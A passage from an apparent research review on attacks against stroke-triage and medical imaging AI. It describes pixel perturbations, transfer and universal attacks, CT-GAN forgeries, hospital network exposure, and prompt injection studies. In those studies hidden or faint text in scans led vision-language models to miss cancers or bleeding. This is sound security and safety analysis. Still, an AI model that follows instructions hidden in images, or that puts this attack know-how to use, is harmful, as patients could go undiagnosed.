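Knowing how often the software already fails helps in judging how much harm an attack could add. Fontanella reports accuracy, averaged over three training runs, for each infarct size from 1 (smallest) to 4 (largest).

| Scan | Ordinary model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| Infarct size 1 | 23.7% | 30.2% |
| Infarct size 2 | 54.2% | 55.0% |
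| Infarct size 3 | 72.1% | 68.7% |
| Infarct size 4 | 87.7% | 84.9% |

The ordinary model gave the wrong answer for about three-quarters of the smallest infarcts. Some of these errors may have been lesions assigned to the wrong side, so the table doesn't give sensitivity. The new model was better on the smallest infarcts and slightly worse on the two largest sizes, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Both models used only 11 slices from each scan, and a small lesion may appear on few of them or none.

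Despite these results, the ordinary model may not have been much worse than a doctor. In an earlier chapter, Fontanella compared it with seven experts who had only the CT scans. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, which shows how hard the task is.

This was a research model, and commercial products may perform better or worse. Their performance can also vary between hospitals. Xu, Yao and Qian cite Chavoshi and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of a commercial haemorrhage detector as showing that patient mix and hospital workflow can substantially affect performance.

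Doctors should not treat a missing LVO flag as proof that the arteries are open. The US Food and Drug Administration has issued a notice that LVO software cannot rule out a blockage. Some products, including e-CTA, don't check every artery.

An attacker gains little by hiding a small infarct that the software would probably have missed anyway. An attack can do the most damage where the software is normally reliable, such as on large infarcts and obvious bleeds, because hospitals have more reason to depend on it there. But doctors are also most likely to see these findings without help.

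### What happens when a flag disappears

In another version of the earlier case, the 68-year-old woman who reaches hospital at ten in the morning has a burst artery. She has a plain CT at 10:25. The triage software would normally detect the blood and send an alert, but an attacker has perturbed the scan, so it sends none.

The missing alert may not matter in her case, because her doctors already suspect a stroke and someone should read the scan immediately. If that doctor sees the blood, treatment proceeds as it would have with the alert. The danger is that the bleed is small, the doctor overlooks it, and the missing alert makes the scan seem safe. She could then receive alteplase while she is bleeding.

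A patient with less typical symptoms is more likely to face a delay. Someone who comes in with a headache after a minor fall may not have a stroke team waiting, and the scan could go unread for an hour or more. Triage software is most useful for this patient because it can flag a scan that nobody knew was urgent, and that benefit is lost if the flag is suppressed.

Now suppose the woman has an LVO, as in the original example. Her plain CT shows no blood, and she has a CTA at 10:35. Normally, an alert would reach the thrombectomy specialists, who may be at another hospital, within minutes. Without the alert, they hear about her only after a doctor reads the scan and calls them. If that happens half an hour later, she loses about 57 million more neurons, at the typical rate of 1.9 million a minute. If the doctor also misses the blockage, she may still receive the clot-dissolving drug, but nobody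 will arrange the thrombectomy.

The effect on a larger group also depends on how long an unflagged scan waits and whether the doctor finds the blockage. If software with a sensitivity of 90% analyzes scans from 100 patients with an LVO, it flags 90 and misses 10. An attack that succeeds on half of the flagged scans reduces sensitivity to 45%, so 55 patients now have no flag, 45 more than before. All of these numbers are invented, including the attack's success rate.

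The next table shows what could happen to those 45 patients, assuming that doctors would have found every blockage the software flagged. In two of the hospitals, doctors find only 80% of the unflagged blockages. Clinicians working without software recognised a similar share, 82%, in the e-CTA experiment, although a wrong "no LVO" result could make doctors do worse.

| How the hospital works | Found without delay | Found 30 minutes late | Missed |
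|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors read every scan at once and find every LVO | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Unflagged scans wait 30 minutes, and doctors find every LVO | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Doctors read every scan at once but find 80% | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| Unflagged scans wait 30 minutes, and doctors find 80% | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The same attack therefore causes no harm in the first hospital, while in the fourth it delays treatment for 36 patients and leaves 9 with an unnoticed blockage. A hospital that immediately reads every scan for suspected stroke avoids the delays, but it avoids the missed blockages only if its doctors don't take the lack of a flag as reassurance.

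The attack would also give doctors less reason to be reassured by an unflagged scan, though the absence of a flag would look the same to them. Suppose the 100 patients are part of a group of 1,000 with suspected stroke, and the software correctly leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged. Before the attack, 10 of the 820 unflagged patients have an LVO, or about 1 in 82. Afterwards, 55 of 865 do, or about 1 in 16.

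## Models that read images and answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a typed question and answers in text, whereas most of the programs described so far produce a score, a label or an outline. The same model can describe a mole, count kidneys or draft a report on a head CT. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose models of this kind. An attacker can mislead them in a way that does not work on an ordinary classifier.

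### How an image becomes part of the question

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it converts into lists of numbers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe how a typical vision-language model adds an image to them. An encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers that summarises each one. A projector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question:

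y = G(P(E(I)), T)

Here I is the image, T the typed question, y the answer, E the encoder, P the projector and G the language model. One common encoder, a version of CLIP, splits an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. CLIP's developers trained it on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption would produce similar numbers.

An attacker can exploit this design by perturbing the pixels to change the encoder's numbers, much as in an attack on a classifier, or by writing text on the image. The encoder may process this text correctly, but the language model cannot reliably distinguish words in the picture from words the user typed, so it may follow them as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. This attack requires no gradients or substitute model, only a chance to alter the image before the model receives it.

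### Hidden text and missed cancers

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested such attacks on images from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers. They used three images each from liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, skin photography, endoscopy and tissue slides. They inserted an instruction to overlook the disease into the typed question, the image itself or another image sent first.

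The researchers also varied how easily a person could see the text in the images. The faint version had dark grey letters with a brightness of 23, on a scale from 0 to 255, against a near-black background with a brightness of 6. This difference of 17 shades is larger than most of the perturbations described earlier, but it affected only the letters. Another version used very small type. The researchers describe both versions as not obvious to a human observer.

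The table shows how often four models from 2024 missed the cancer, averaged over the different placements and styles of text.

| Model | No inserted instruction | Inserted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 78% to 11%. The researchers counted an answer as harmless if it stated that the model was ignoring the disease as instructed, because a reader would notice that something was wrong.

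The article reports 594 attacks, although the sample sizes for the four rates in the right-hand column add up to 509. The attacks reused the same 18 patients, so the percentages could be quite different with other images. Every patient had cancer, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

The models also responded very differently to faint text, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text was about as harmful as large, clear text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% with clear text to 33% with faint text. Claude 3 Opus's fell from 69% to 14%, which is lower than with no inserted text. Claude 3 Opus probably could not read the faint letters, so making text hard for people to see can also prevent a model from reading it.

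Clusmann and colleagues tried reminding the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. With the ethical reminder, the share of attacks on it that succeeded fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### Whether newer models do better

More capable models might be easier to mislead with text in an image because they are better at following instructions. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a preliminary test on pictures of a tiger, not medical images, in which the text generally worked better against models with more parameters. The test did not require the text to be faint.

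A July 2026 study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, allows a comparison between two generations of one model. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed four models 100 short clips and asked questions such as whether a needle was still inside the patient or whether a polyp was visible. They then added a small text box in the corner of the video. The text gave a false result that appeared to come from another detection program, and it contained no command.

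The table shows results without the box and with the box on screen throughout. The bleeding results come from ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without, each tested three times.

| Model | Accuracy, all tasks | Sensitivity for bleeding | Specificity for bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% → 22% | 100% → 57% | 73% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% → 50% | 100% → 77% | 90% → 67% |
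| o4-mini-high | 65% → 24% | 80% → 50% | 97% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% → 16% | 100% → 42% | 70% → 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly more robust to the attack than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and some of its answers included a warning that the text did not match the video. It was still wrong half the time. Newer models were not always more robust, since o4-mini-high and Qwen 2.5-VL both came out after Gemini 1.5 Pro and did about as badly under attack. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the study does not show how models released in 2026 would perform.

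"Bleeding" here means blood visible on camera during surgery, not intracranial haemorrhage on a CT scan. Red blood in a colour video is probably much easier for a general-purpose model to recognise than a small bright area on a grey scan.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested less obvious false text, made to look like a readout from surgical equipment. With this text, o4-mini-high found only 50% of the bleeds, the same as with the more obvious box. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 93%, compared with 77% with the obvious box.

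Most clips contained about 750 frames, and false text on the last frame alone reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy across all tasks from 65% to 39%. Similarly, a false statement on one CT slice might affect the model's answer about the whole scan, while a perturbation may have to work on every slice that shows the bleed, but these experiments did not test either possibility.

The researchers also had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a final answer. With false text on the screen, the models made mistakes in these steps too. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues concluded that the text distorts how a model perceives the video, not just its final decision. However, the model had already processed the false text when it wrote the first step, so it could have produced steps that fit it. Working step by step raised the share of bleeds that Qwen 2.5-VL found from 42%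 to 67%, but lowered o4-mini-high's share from 50% to 37%.

### Perturbations built on open models

An attacker cannot compute gradients for GPT or Gemini because their developers keep the weights private. The attacker can instead use gradients from open encoders such as CLIP to perturb an image's pixels, and rely on the perturbation transferring to the private model, as with ordinary classifiers.

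Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, did this with 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound. Their program first located the part of the image that mattered for the diagnosis and left it alone. It then chose up to ten squares of background and changed their pixels by up to 16/255. In simplified form, it looked for the perturbation δ that made this similarity as large as possible:

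cos(E(I + M · δ), E(target))

M is 1 inside the chosen squares and 0 elsewhere, so only the background changes. E is an open encoder, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The researchers made the target from a white picture with a false diagnosis written on it, so the perturbation pushed the background towards the encoder's representation of written text without adding legible words. Another part of the program drew the substitute model's attention away from the diseased area.

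The researchers used a GPT model to score, from 0 to 1, how much each new answer differed from the original diagnosis. On MRI, the score was 0.49 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 0.44 and 0.93 for four open models. A score of 0.49 does not mean that 49% of the diagnoses were wrong. The paper labels its ultrasound scores for GPT-5 as "predicted", so it is unclear whether anyone measured them.

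In one example, a model described a possible tumour on a brain MRI but, after the attack, described the scan as normal. This kind of error would matter most for stroke, but a single example does not show how often it happens.

The limit of 16/255 is fairly large and would be about 5 HU on a head CT displayed in the usual brain window. Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images at 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant noticeable changes and 5 meant no visible difference, although Ghosh and colleagues call the changes imperceptible. Smaller limits weakened the attack. The score for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.48 at 16/255 to 0.34 at 8/255 and 0.33 at 4/255.

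Zhang, Bai and colleagues, by contrast, concentrated the perturbation on the parts of the image that best matched a written description of it. They used PGD to move the encoder's output for the altered image away from its outputs for the original image and the description. In a case study, they altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to classify each as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity. They report an attack success rate of 61%.

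This figure is hard to interpret, as are the success rates that Curl and colleagues reported. The researchers counted any wrong category as a success and did not report GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original X-rays, so some of the 61% may be mistakes it would have made anyway. In the example they show, GPT-4.1 changed a correct answer of lung opacity to COVID-19, with high confidence and a list of invented findings to support it.

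Some pixels can also change by more than the stated limit of 8/255. The paper describes this limit as a maximum in one place, but the method treats it as an average over all pixels. The method gives every pixel a limit of 1.6/255 and distributes the rest according to how relevant each area is. If the relevant area were a quarter of the image and the program divided the rest evenly within it, each pixel there could change by 27.2/255.

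The same team also tested newer models, but only on everyday photographs. Using three substitute encoders, they made GPT-5.4 describe the image wrongly in 81.7% of cases and GPT-4o in 80.0%. Gemini's improvement against false text therefore does not mean that newer models in general resist perturbed pixels.

### Errors on images that nobody altered

These models can give wrong answers even when nobody has attacked them. For *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues collected 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 comparable images of typical anatomy. They call the rare cases "natural adversarial" images because people find them easy but models often get them wrong. Nobody had changed the pixels to cause an error.

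The questions tested basic perception, such as how many kidneys an image showed or which side of the body the heart pointed to, rather than diagnosis. Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5 scored 80% and 44%. Three medical students with little radiology experience averaged 91% and 83%.

Many of the wrong answers described normal anatomy. When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Larger models were not much better. In one family, accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% for the smallest model and 25.9% for the largest, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The models rarely chose "unsure" when they had that option.

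Mayer and colleagues chose images for which the usual answer is wrong, so 28% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary patients. The result is still relevant to attacks, because it suggests that these models often rely on what is common instead of what the image shows. When the typed question falsely suggested unusual anatomy, the models failed on the typical images instead. The false text in the surgical videos had a similar effect.

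### Stroke scans and stroke software

None of these experiments includes results for stroke scans, and a brief search of recent preprints found no attacks on vision-language models that used them. The closest evidence is the brain tumour example from Ghosh and colleagues and the three liver CT images from Clusmann and colleagues. On liver CT, inserted instructions raised the miss rate by an average of 58 percentage points.

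The air around the head appears black on a CT, so it would be a convenient place for faint text. Clusmann and colleagues used dark letters on a dark background for the faint version of their text because radiology images usually have a black background.

However, hidden instructions work only on a model that can read and follow them. A haemorrhage detector like the one Burduja and colleagues built has no language model, so it would process letters on the scan only as pixels. The letters might still change its score, but it could not follow an instruction to ignore a bleed. The e-CTA software would probably discard any text in the margin when it removes the skull and isolates the blood vessels.

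General-purpose models are also not substitutes for regulator-cleared stroke software. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues describe the models they tested as research tools without approval for clinical use. The miss rates in these experiments would be directly relevant to stroke care if a hospital, or a doctor looking for a quick second opinion, gave a patient's scan to a general-purpose model.

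## Whether it could happen in a hospital and whether doctors would notice

Someone attacking stroke software in a working hospital would need access to the scan and enough knowledge of the model to compute a harmful change. They would also have to make the change before the software runs, and the change would have to survive the hospital's storage and the software's own image processing. Most of the experiments described so far assumed that the attacker could do all of this.

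### Access to the scan

Van Ginneken and Finlayson disagreed about how well hospitals protect their images. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested this in a real hospital in *CT-GAN*. With the hospital's permission, they scanned a medical dummy in its CT scanner and intercepted the images without the staff noticing. The hospital's network carried the images unencrypted. Within ten minutes, they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff.

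The paper's abstract says the team also manipulated scans in the hospital, but the paper's account of the test describes only interception. Still, someone who can intercept unencrypted images at that point could probably alter them too. This hospital clearly did not fit van Ginneken's description of well-protected medical data, but a single test from several years ago is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

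Some attackers may not need to enter the hospital, because many imaging servers can be reached over the internet. In a quick search, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed online. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Anyone could view those images without hacking tools, but not necessarily replace them. New weaknesses also keep appearing. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, November 2026) reports a recall of widely used imaging software over a critical security flaw.

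People who already work with the images have the easiest access to them. Mirsky and colleagues cite a report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders.

### How much the attacker has to know

An insider at a hospital may be able to change a scan but is unlikely to have the weights of a vendor's model. Bortsova and colleagues studied attackers in this position who also cannot query the model, so they have to build the perturbation using a substitute model. The study tested two standard networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and slides of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. The researchers split each collection of training images into two halves with no patients in common, so that the substitute could be trained on different images from the model under attack.

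The table shows AUROC, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks and both designs. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy images above diseased ones.

| Attacker's substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
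| Different design, different images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many different images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An attacker who copied both the design and the training images made all three models worse than guessing. An attacker who had neither did much less damage, but it was still serious. The chest X-ray model's AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.65, which the paper presents as 87% of the original. Because guessing scores 0.5, this means the model lost 40% of its advantage over guessing. The retinal model lost 56%.

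An outsider attacking commercial stroke software would probably have neither its design nor its training scans. Their substitute model might also match the target less closely than any in this experiment, because Bortsova and colleagues drew the "different" images from the same collection, while a vendor's private scans may come from other hospitals and scanners.

Many medical models are pretrained on everyday photographs, which can remove much of this protection. The next table shows AUROC before and after the attack when the substitute model had a different design from the target but the same training images.

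| Pretrained on everyday photographs | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Neither model | 0.86 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.71 |
| Only the attacked model | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.59 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Only the substitute | 0.86 → 0.71 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.69 |

On the retinal images, shared pretraining made transfer far more successful. When the two models also had the same design, the AUROC fell to 0.00, so the attacked model ranked every diseased eye below every healthy one. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some of the features they learned from photographs and so make similar mistakes. Pretraining had improved the retinal model most and the lymph node model not at all, and its effect on transfer was also largest for the retinal images and smallest for the lymph node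 images. This may explain why the black-box attack by Finlayson and colleagues was so effective on retinal images, since their two models shared a design and a pretrained starting point.

Models trained on a tenth of the images gave a similar result. Without pretraining, their scores barely fell under attacks made with a substitute model trained on different images, although the retinal model scored only 0.61 before the attack. With pretraining, the retinal model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.45 under an attack made with a model of a different design. A small private dataset is therefore not enough to protect a model. None of these experiments used CT, and an outsider usually can't tell whether a stroke vendor used pretraining.

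The attacker also has to decide how visible the perturbation can be. Bortsova and colleagues compared several sizes and chose an ε of 0.01 of the pixel range, about two and a half shades of grey. At that size they could barely see the change on retinal images and slides, but could already see it faintly on X-rays. Larger perturbations worked better. With PGD, the AUROC on X-rays fell from 0.65 at half the chosen size to 0.57 at the chosen size and 0.45 at three times that size. When they shuffled the pixels of the largest perturbation, the AUROC was still 0.74, so the harm came from the pattern rather than the amount of change.

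They concluded that medical models may not be very easy to attack without access to their weights, because the perturbations became visible before they became highly effective. That conclusion fits the X-ray results better than the results for the pretrained retinal models, which failed badly under a change that was almost invisible. Van Ginneken, who doubted that anyone would tamper with hospital images, co-authored the paper, which describes adversarial attacks as a possible large threat to medicine. Its results give some support to both positions.

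### Time before the software runs

Triage software may send its alert within minutes of a scan. The woman in the earlier example had her plain CT at 10:25. An intruder who altered it in the archive at 11:00 could still mislead a doctor who opened it later, but the alert would already have gone out. To suppress the alert, an attacker would have to change the scan on its way to the software, which probably means automating the attack.

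A universal perturbation makes this much faster because the attacker computes the pattern in advance and only has to add it to each scan. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such patterns on seven network designs trained to classify skin lesions and retinal OCT scans and to check chest X-rays for pneumonia. They limited the pattern's overall strength to a few per cent of that of an average image, a different measure from ε. They describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

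A single pattern changed Inception-v3's answer for 92% of skin images, 82% of X-rays and 70% of OCT scans. Random patterns of the same strength changed 14%, 2% and 1%. These figures don't measure how much disease the model missed, but another test by Hirano and colleagues gives a better indication. They computed a weaker pattern, with a limit of 2%, to make the model call every chest X-ray normal. With this pattern added, the model called 96% of 540 test images normal, although half of the 540 showed pneumonia. It therefore flagged at most 21 images, so its sensitivity for pneumonia was at most 8%. The other six model designs were about as vulnerable.

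The patterns rarely worked on a network of another design. Those built on Inception-v3 changed about 45% of the other designs' answers on skin images, 10% on X-rays and 2% on OCT scans. Patterns designed to produce one particular answer did no better than chance. The networks all had the same training images and the same kind of pretraining, and Bortsova and colleagues' perturbations often transferred well under those conditions. A pattern that has to work on every image may depend more on the details of one network.

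A universal perturbation therefore saves time but requires better knowledge of the model. The attacker may not need medical images, though. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that patterns made with everyday photographs also fooled medical models pretrained on such photographs.

### A change that survives

Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the altered image goes straight into the network. They had already shrunk the X-rays to 256 × 256 pixels, so their attacker didn't have to alter a full-size file in a way that would survive the shrinking. Hirano and colleagues likewise used small images, of 299 × 299 pixels.

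These results don't show what would happen in a hospital. A change of two and a half shades would survive rounding to whole shades of grey, but resizing could blur it. Software like e-CTA, which moves the brain to a standard position, might also shift and blur a fixed pattern before the neural network receives it. An attacker who knew these steps could allow for them, but otherwise would have to guess them as well as the network's design, training data and pretraining.

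Larger changes avoid most of these problems. If someone draws a tumour into a scan or paints over one, the change remains after rounding and resizing.

### Whether doctors would notice a small perturbation

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues argue that radiologists may easily catch an attack that leaves the visible anatomy unchanged, because the software's answer would not match what they see.

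The argument that doctors would notice is weaker for early infarcts, which are often borderline, and for triage software, because doctors have nothing on the screen to disagree with when a flag is suppressed.

There is little evidence on whether doctors would notice the perturbation itself. Bortsova and colleagues judged visibility themselves by comparing the altered image with the original, which a hospital doctor would not have. They recommend a blinded study with medical experts. On head CT, the scanner's noise is often several times larger than an effective perturbation might be, so a doctor who saw extra grain would have little reason to suspect an attack.

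### Redrawn lung scans

Mirsky and colleagues built CT-GAN, a program that changes the anatomy in the image, so it can deceive doctors as well as software. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers used a free collection of 888 CT scans to train one version to fill a small region of a lung scan with a cancerous-looking nodule and another to fill it with healthy-looking tissue.

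The researchers then paid three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 100 scans, 70 altered and 30 authentic. For the first 80, the radiologists did not know that anyone had altered scans. A lung cancer detector that had won a million-dollar competition analyzed the same 80. The table combines the three radiologists' readings.

| Scans | Radiologists reported cancer | Software reported cancer |
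|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer removed | 9 of 90 readings | 4 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| 10 with real cancer | 29 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
| 10 without cancer | 0 of 30 readings | 0 of 10 |

The radiologists missed 90% of the removed cancers by this count, although the paper's introduction gives 94%. They agreed that a third of the patients with added cancers needed an immediate biopsy or surgery. When the researchers asked whether anything in the scans looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise near a removed nodule, and the others mentioned nothing.

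The paper describes the software as completely fooled, but the software still reported cancer in four patients whose nodules the researchers had removed. Its errors also differ from those in the perturbation experiments. If someone has erased a nodule, software that finds none has read the scan correctly, and adversarial training would not restore the missing evidence.

Before the last 20 scans, the researchers told the three radiologists about the attack. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed cancers according to the paper's introduction, or 70% and 90% according to its results section. Each radiologist read only five scans of each kind, so 60% and 87% would be 9 and 13 of 15 readings. The warning seems to have helped with added cancers, where there was something to inspect, but hardly at all with removed ones.

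When the researchers used a cruder method, automatically pasting real nodules into ten healthy scans, a radiologist identified all ten as fake. The same radiologist also called three of ten authentic scans fake.

The researchers write that CT-GAN would work for other conditions, and they show it adding brain tumours to MRI scans. One of their fraud scenarios involves adding a small brain haemorrhage, but they didn't test stroke scans on radiologists. Removing a bleed would be more dangerous than adding one, because the patient might then receive alteplase. However, the nodules were only 10 to 16 millimetres across, and a large bleed often pushes the surrounding brain out of place, which a convincing forgery would also have to correct.

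### Altered mammograms and generated X-rays

Zhou and colleagues did a similar experiment in Pittsburgh, with mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained a model to detect breast cancer and two generators to add or remove signs of it. The alterations changed the model's answer for 69.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer changed the answer for 42 of 44 images, and adding them did so for 209 of 319. Even on unaltered images, the model found only 44 of 74 cancers.

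Five breast radiologists then tried to tell altered images from real ones. They marked each image as real, not real or unsure, so they had reason to suspect that some were altered. After reading about 440 images, they studied 100 sets that each showed a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between them. They then read another 440 images. The table shows how many real and altered images they identified correctly before and after this training.

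| Reader's experience | Altered images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Training clearly helped the reader with 12 years of experience. The reader with 13 years found more altered images but also called about half of the real ones fake or was unsure about them. The least experienced reader got worse at finding altered images. Images with a cancer removed are the most relevant kind for missed findings. The readers caught 24% to 68% of these before training and 22% to 84% afterwards.

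The readers did not make diagnoses, so the experiment can't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. They also didn't have the patients' notes or earlier scans, which Zhou and colleagues say can expose a completely fabricated image. An image with one altered region would be harder to catch this way, particularly in an emergency, when doctors may have no earlier brain scan to compare it with.

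More recent generators can produce a whole X-ray. Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested 17 radiologists from six countries, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the publisher. The radiologists first assessed 154 X-rays, half of them generated by GPT-4o, without knowing the purpose of the study. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 7 of the 17 (41%) spontaneously said that some images were AI-generated, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

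Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they distinguished real from generated images with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience. On a second set of chest X-rays from a specialised generator, average accuracy was 70%. Four vision-language models also made errors. On the first set, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached 85% and 83%, but Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro were below 60%.

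The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated images, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. They evidently read the generated images much as they read real ones, which matters if an attacker wants a doctor to believe a false finding.

These X-rays were entirely generated, not altered from scans of real patients, so the study does not show how well doctors would spot that a lesion had been removed from a real scan. Tordjman expects generated CT and MRI scans to come next. CT-GAN already altered parts of real CT scans in 2019, and altering a stroke scan would only require changing one region.

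### Whether an intruder has easier options

Ransomware is the obvious example of the simpler attacks the sceptics have in mind. Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety* describes an attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center that closed clinics across the state, cancelled elective procedures and disrupted access to records.

The experiments with altered anatomy strengthen the sceptics' argument against small perturbations in particular. Someone who wants a hospital to miss a finding could erase it from the image. This also fools the doctor and does not depend on the model's design, training data or pretraining.

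Bortsova and colleagues, by contrast, consider small perturbations the more likely attack, because redrawn images may look unrealistic and the generators need large training sets and are hard to control. For small lung nodules, however, 888 free scans were enough for CT-GAN to make alterations that fooled radiologists. The objection may still hold for stroke, since none of these studies shows that a generator can remove a bleed convincingly. Perturbations also have the advantage that the same calculation works for any finding the model detects.

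A perturbation would also suit an attacker who can alter only the copy that the software receives, but so would a cruder change, because the doctor would never open that copy. In the hospital that Mirsky and colleagues tested, the scanner sent each scan over the network twice, to two different systems. If a hospital sends one copy to the stroke software and another to the archive, the doctor could read an untouched scan while the software reads an altered one.

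For stroke detection, the sceptics are therefore probably right that a computed perturbation is rarely an intruder's best option. Their argument is less reassuring about tampering in general, because one of the easier options is to change the scan itself.

### Whether it has already happened

A brief news search found no documented case of anyone altering a patient's scan to mislead diagnostic software or a doctor. It did find reports of unauthorised access, theft and ransomware. This fits the sceptics' view of what criminals prefer, but it is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a scan.

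Hospitals can take months to discover an intruder. In November and December 2025, an unauthorised user accessed the image archive (PACS) of six South Korean military hospitals, according to the Korean newspaper Asia Today's *군, 115만명 의료정보 담긴 시스템 뚫렸다* (2026). The military did not discover the intrusion until a security audit in April 2026, and investigators have not confirmed whether any data left the system, which held images of 1.15 million people. The American imaging company Vital Imaging noticed unauthorised activity in February 2025 but did not finish working out whose information the stolen files contained until February 2026, according to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026).

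Those investigators were looking for stolen data. To find an altered scan, a hospital would need an untouched copy and a reason to compare the two. The radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment rarely had such a reason. Even after the warning, they had little confidence in their judgements, and Mirsky and colleagues suspect that doctors in that position would often not report a suspicious scan.

The software's ordinary errors could also hide a small number of attacks. A haemorrhage detector with a sensitivity of 90% that reads scans from 500 patients with bleeding each year would miss about 50 of them without any attack, and that number would typically vary by about seven through chance. If an attacker hid five more bleeds, the hospital could not tell from the total. If the attacker hid half of the bleeds the software normally flags, misses would rise to about 275, and someone would probably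 investigate. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against large, indiscriminate attacks than against an attack on a few chosen patients.

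## Whether defences survive an attacker who knows about them

Researchers have tried to protect diagnostic models from altered scans by training them on perturbed images, cleaning each image before the model reads it, and adding a tampering detector. Many of these defences do well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. An adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, is a much harder test, and researchers have tested few medical defences against one.

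### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training gives the model perturbed images with their correct labels. Researchers usually write its goal as a minimum of a maximum:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

For each training image x with label y, the program searches, usually with PGD, for the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. E is the average over the training images.

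Training has to alternate between finding the worst perturbations and updating the weights, because each update changes which perturbations are worst. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* describes a preliminary test of a shortcut, retraining the model on perturbed images already made with its previous version. This did not make the model more robust.

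The invented linear detector from earlier helps explain both the benefit and the drawback. An attacker could lower its score by 4.19 because each of its 262,144 weights contributed a little. Suppose training reduced every weight to zero except those for an area of 10,000 pixels where bleeding usually appears, and the scan with the bleed still scored +2. The same perturbation could then lower the score by only 0.16, so the detector would still flag the scan. But the ignored pixels may have contained weak but real signs of bleeding, and without them the detector would make more mistakes on unaltered scans.

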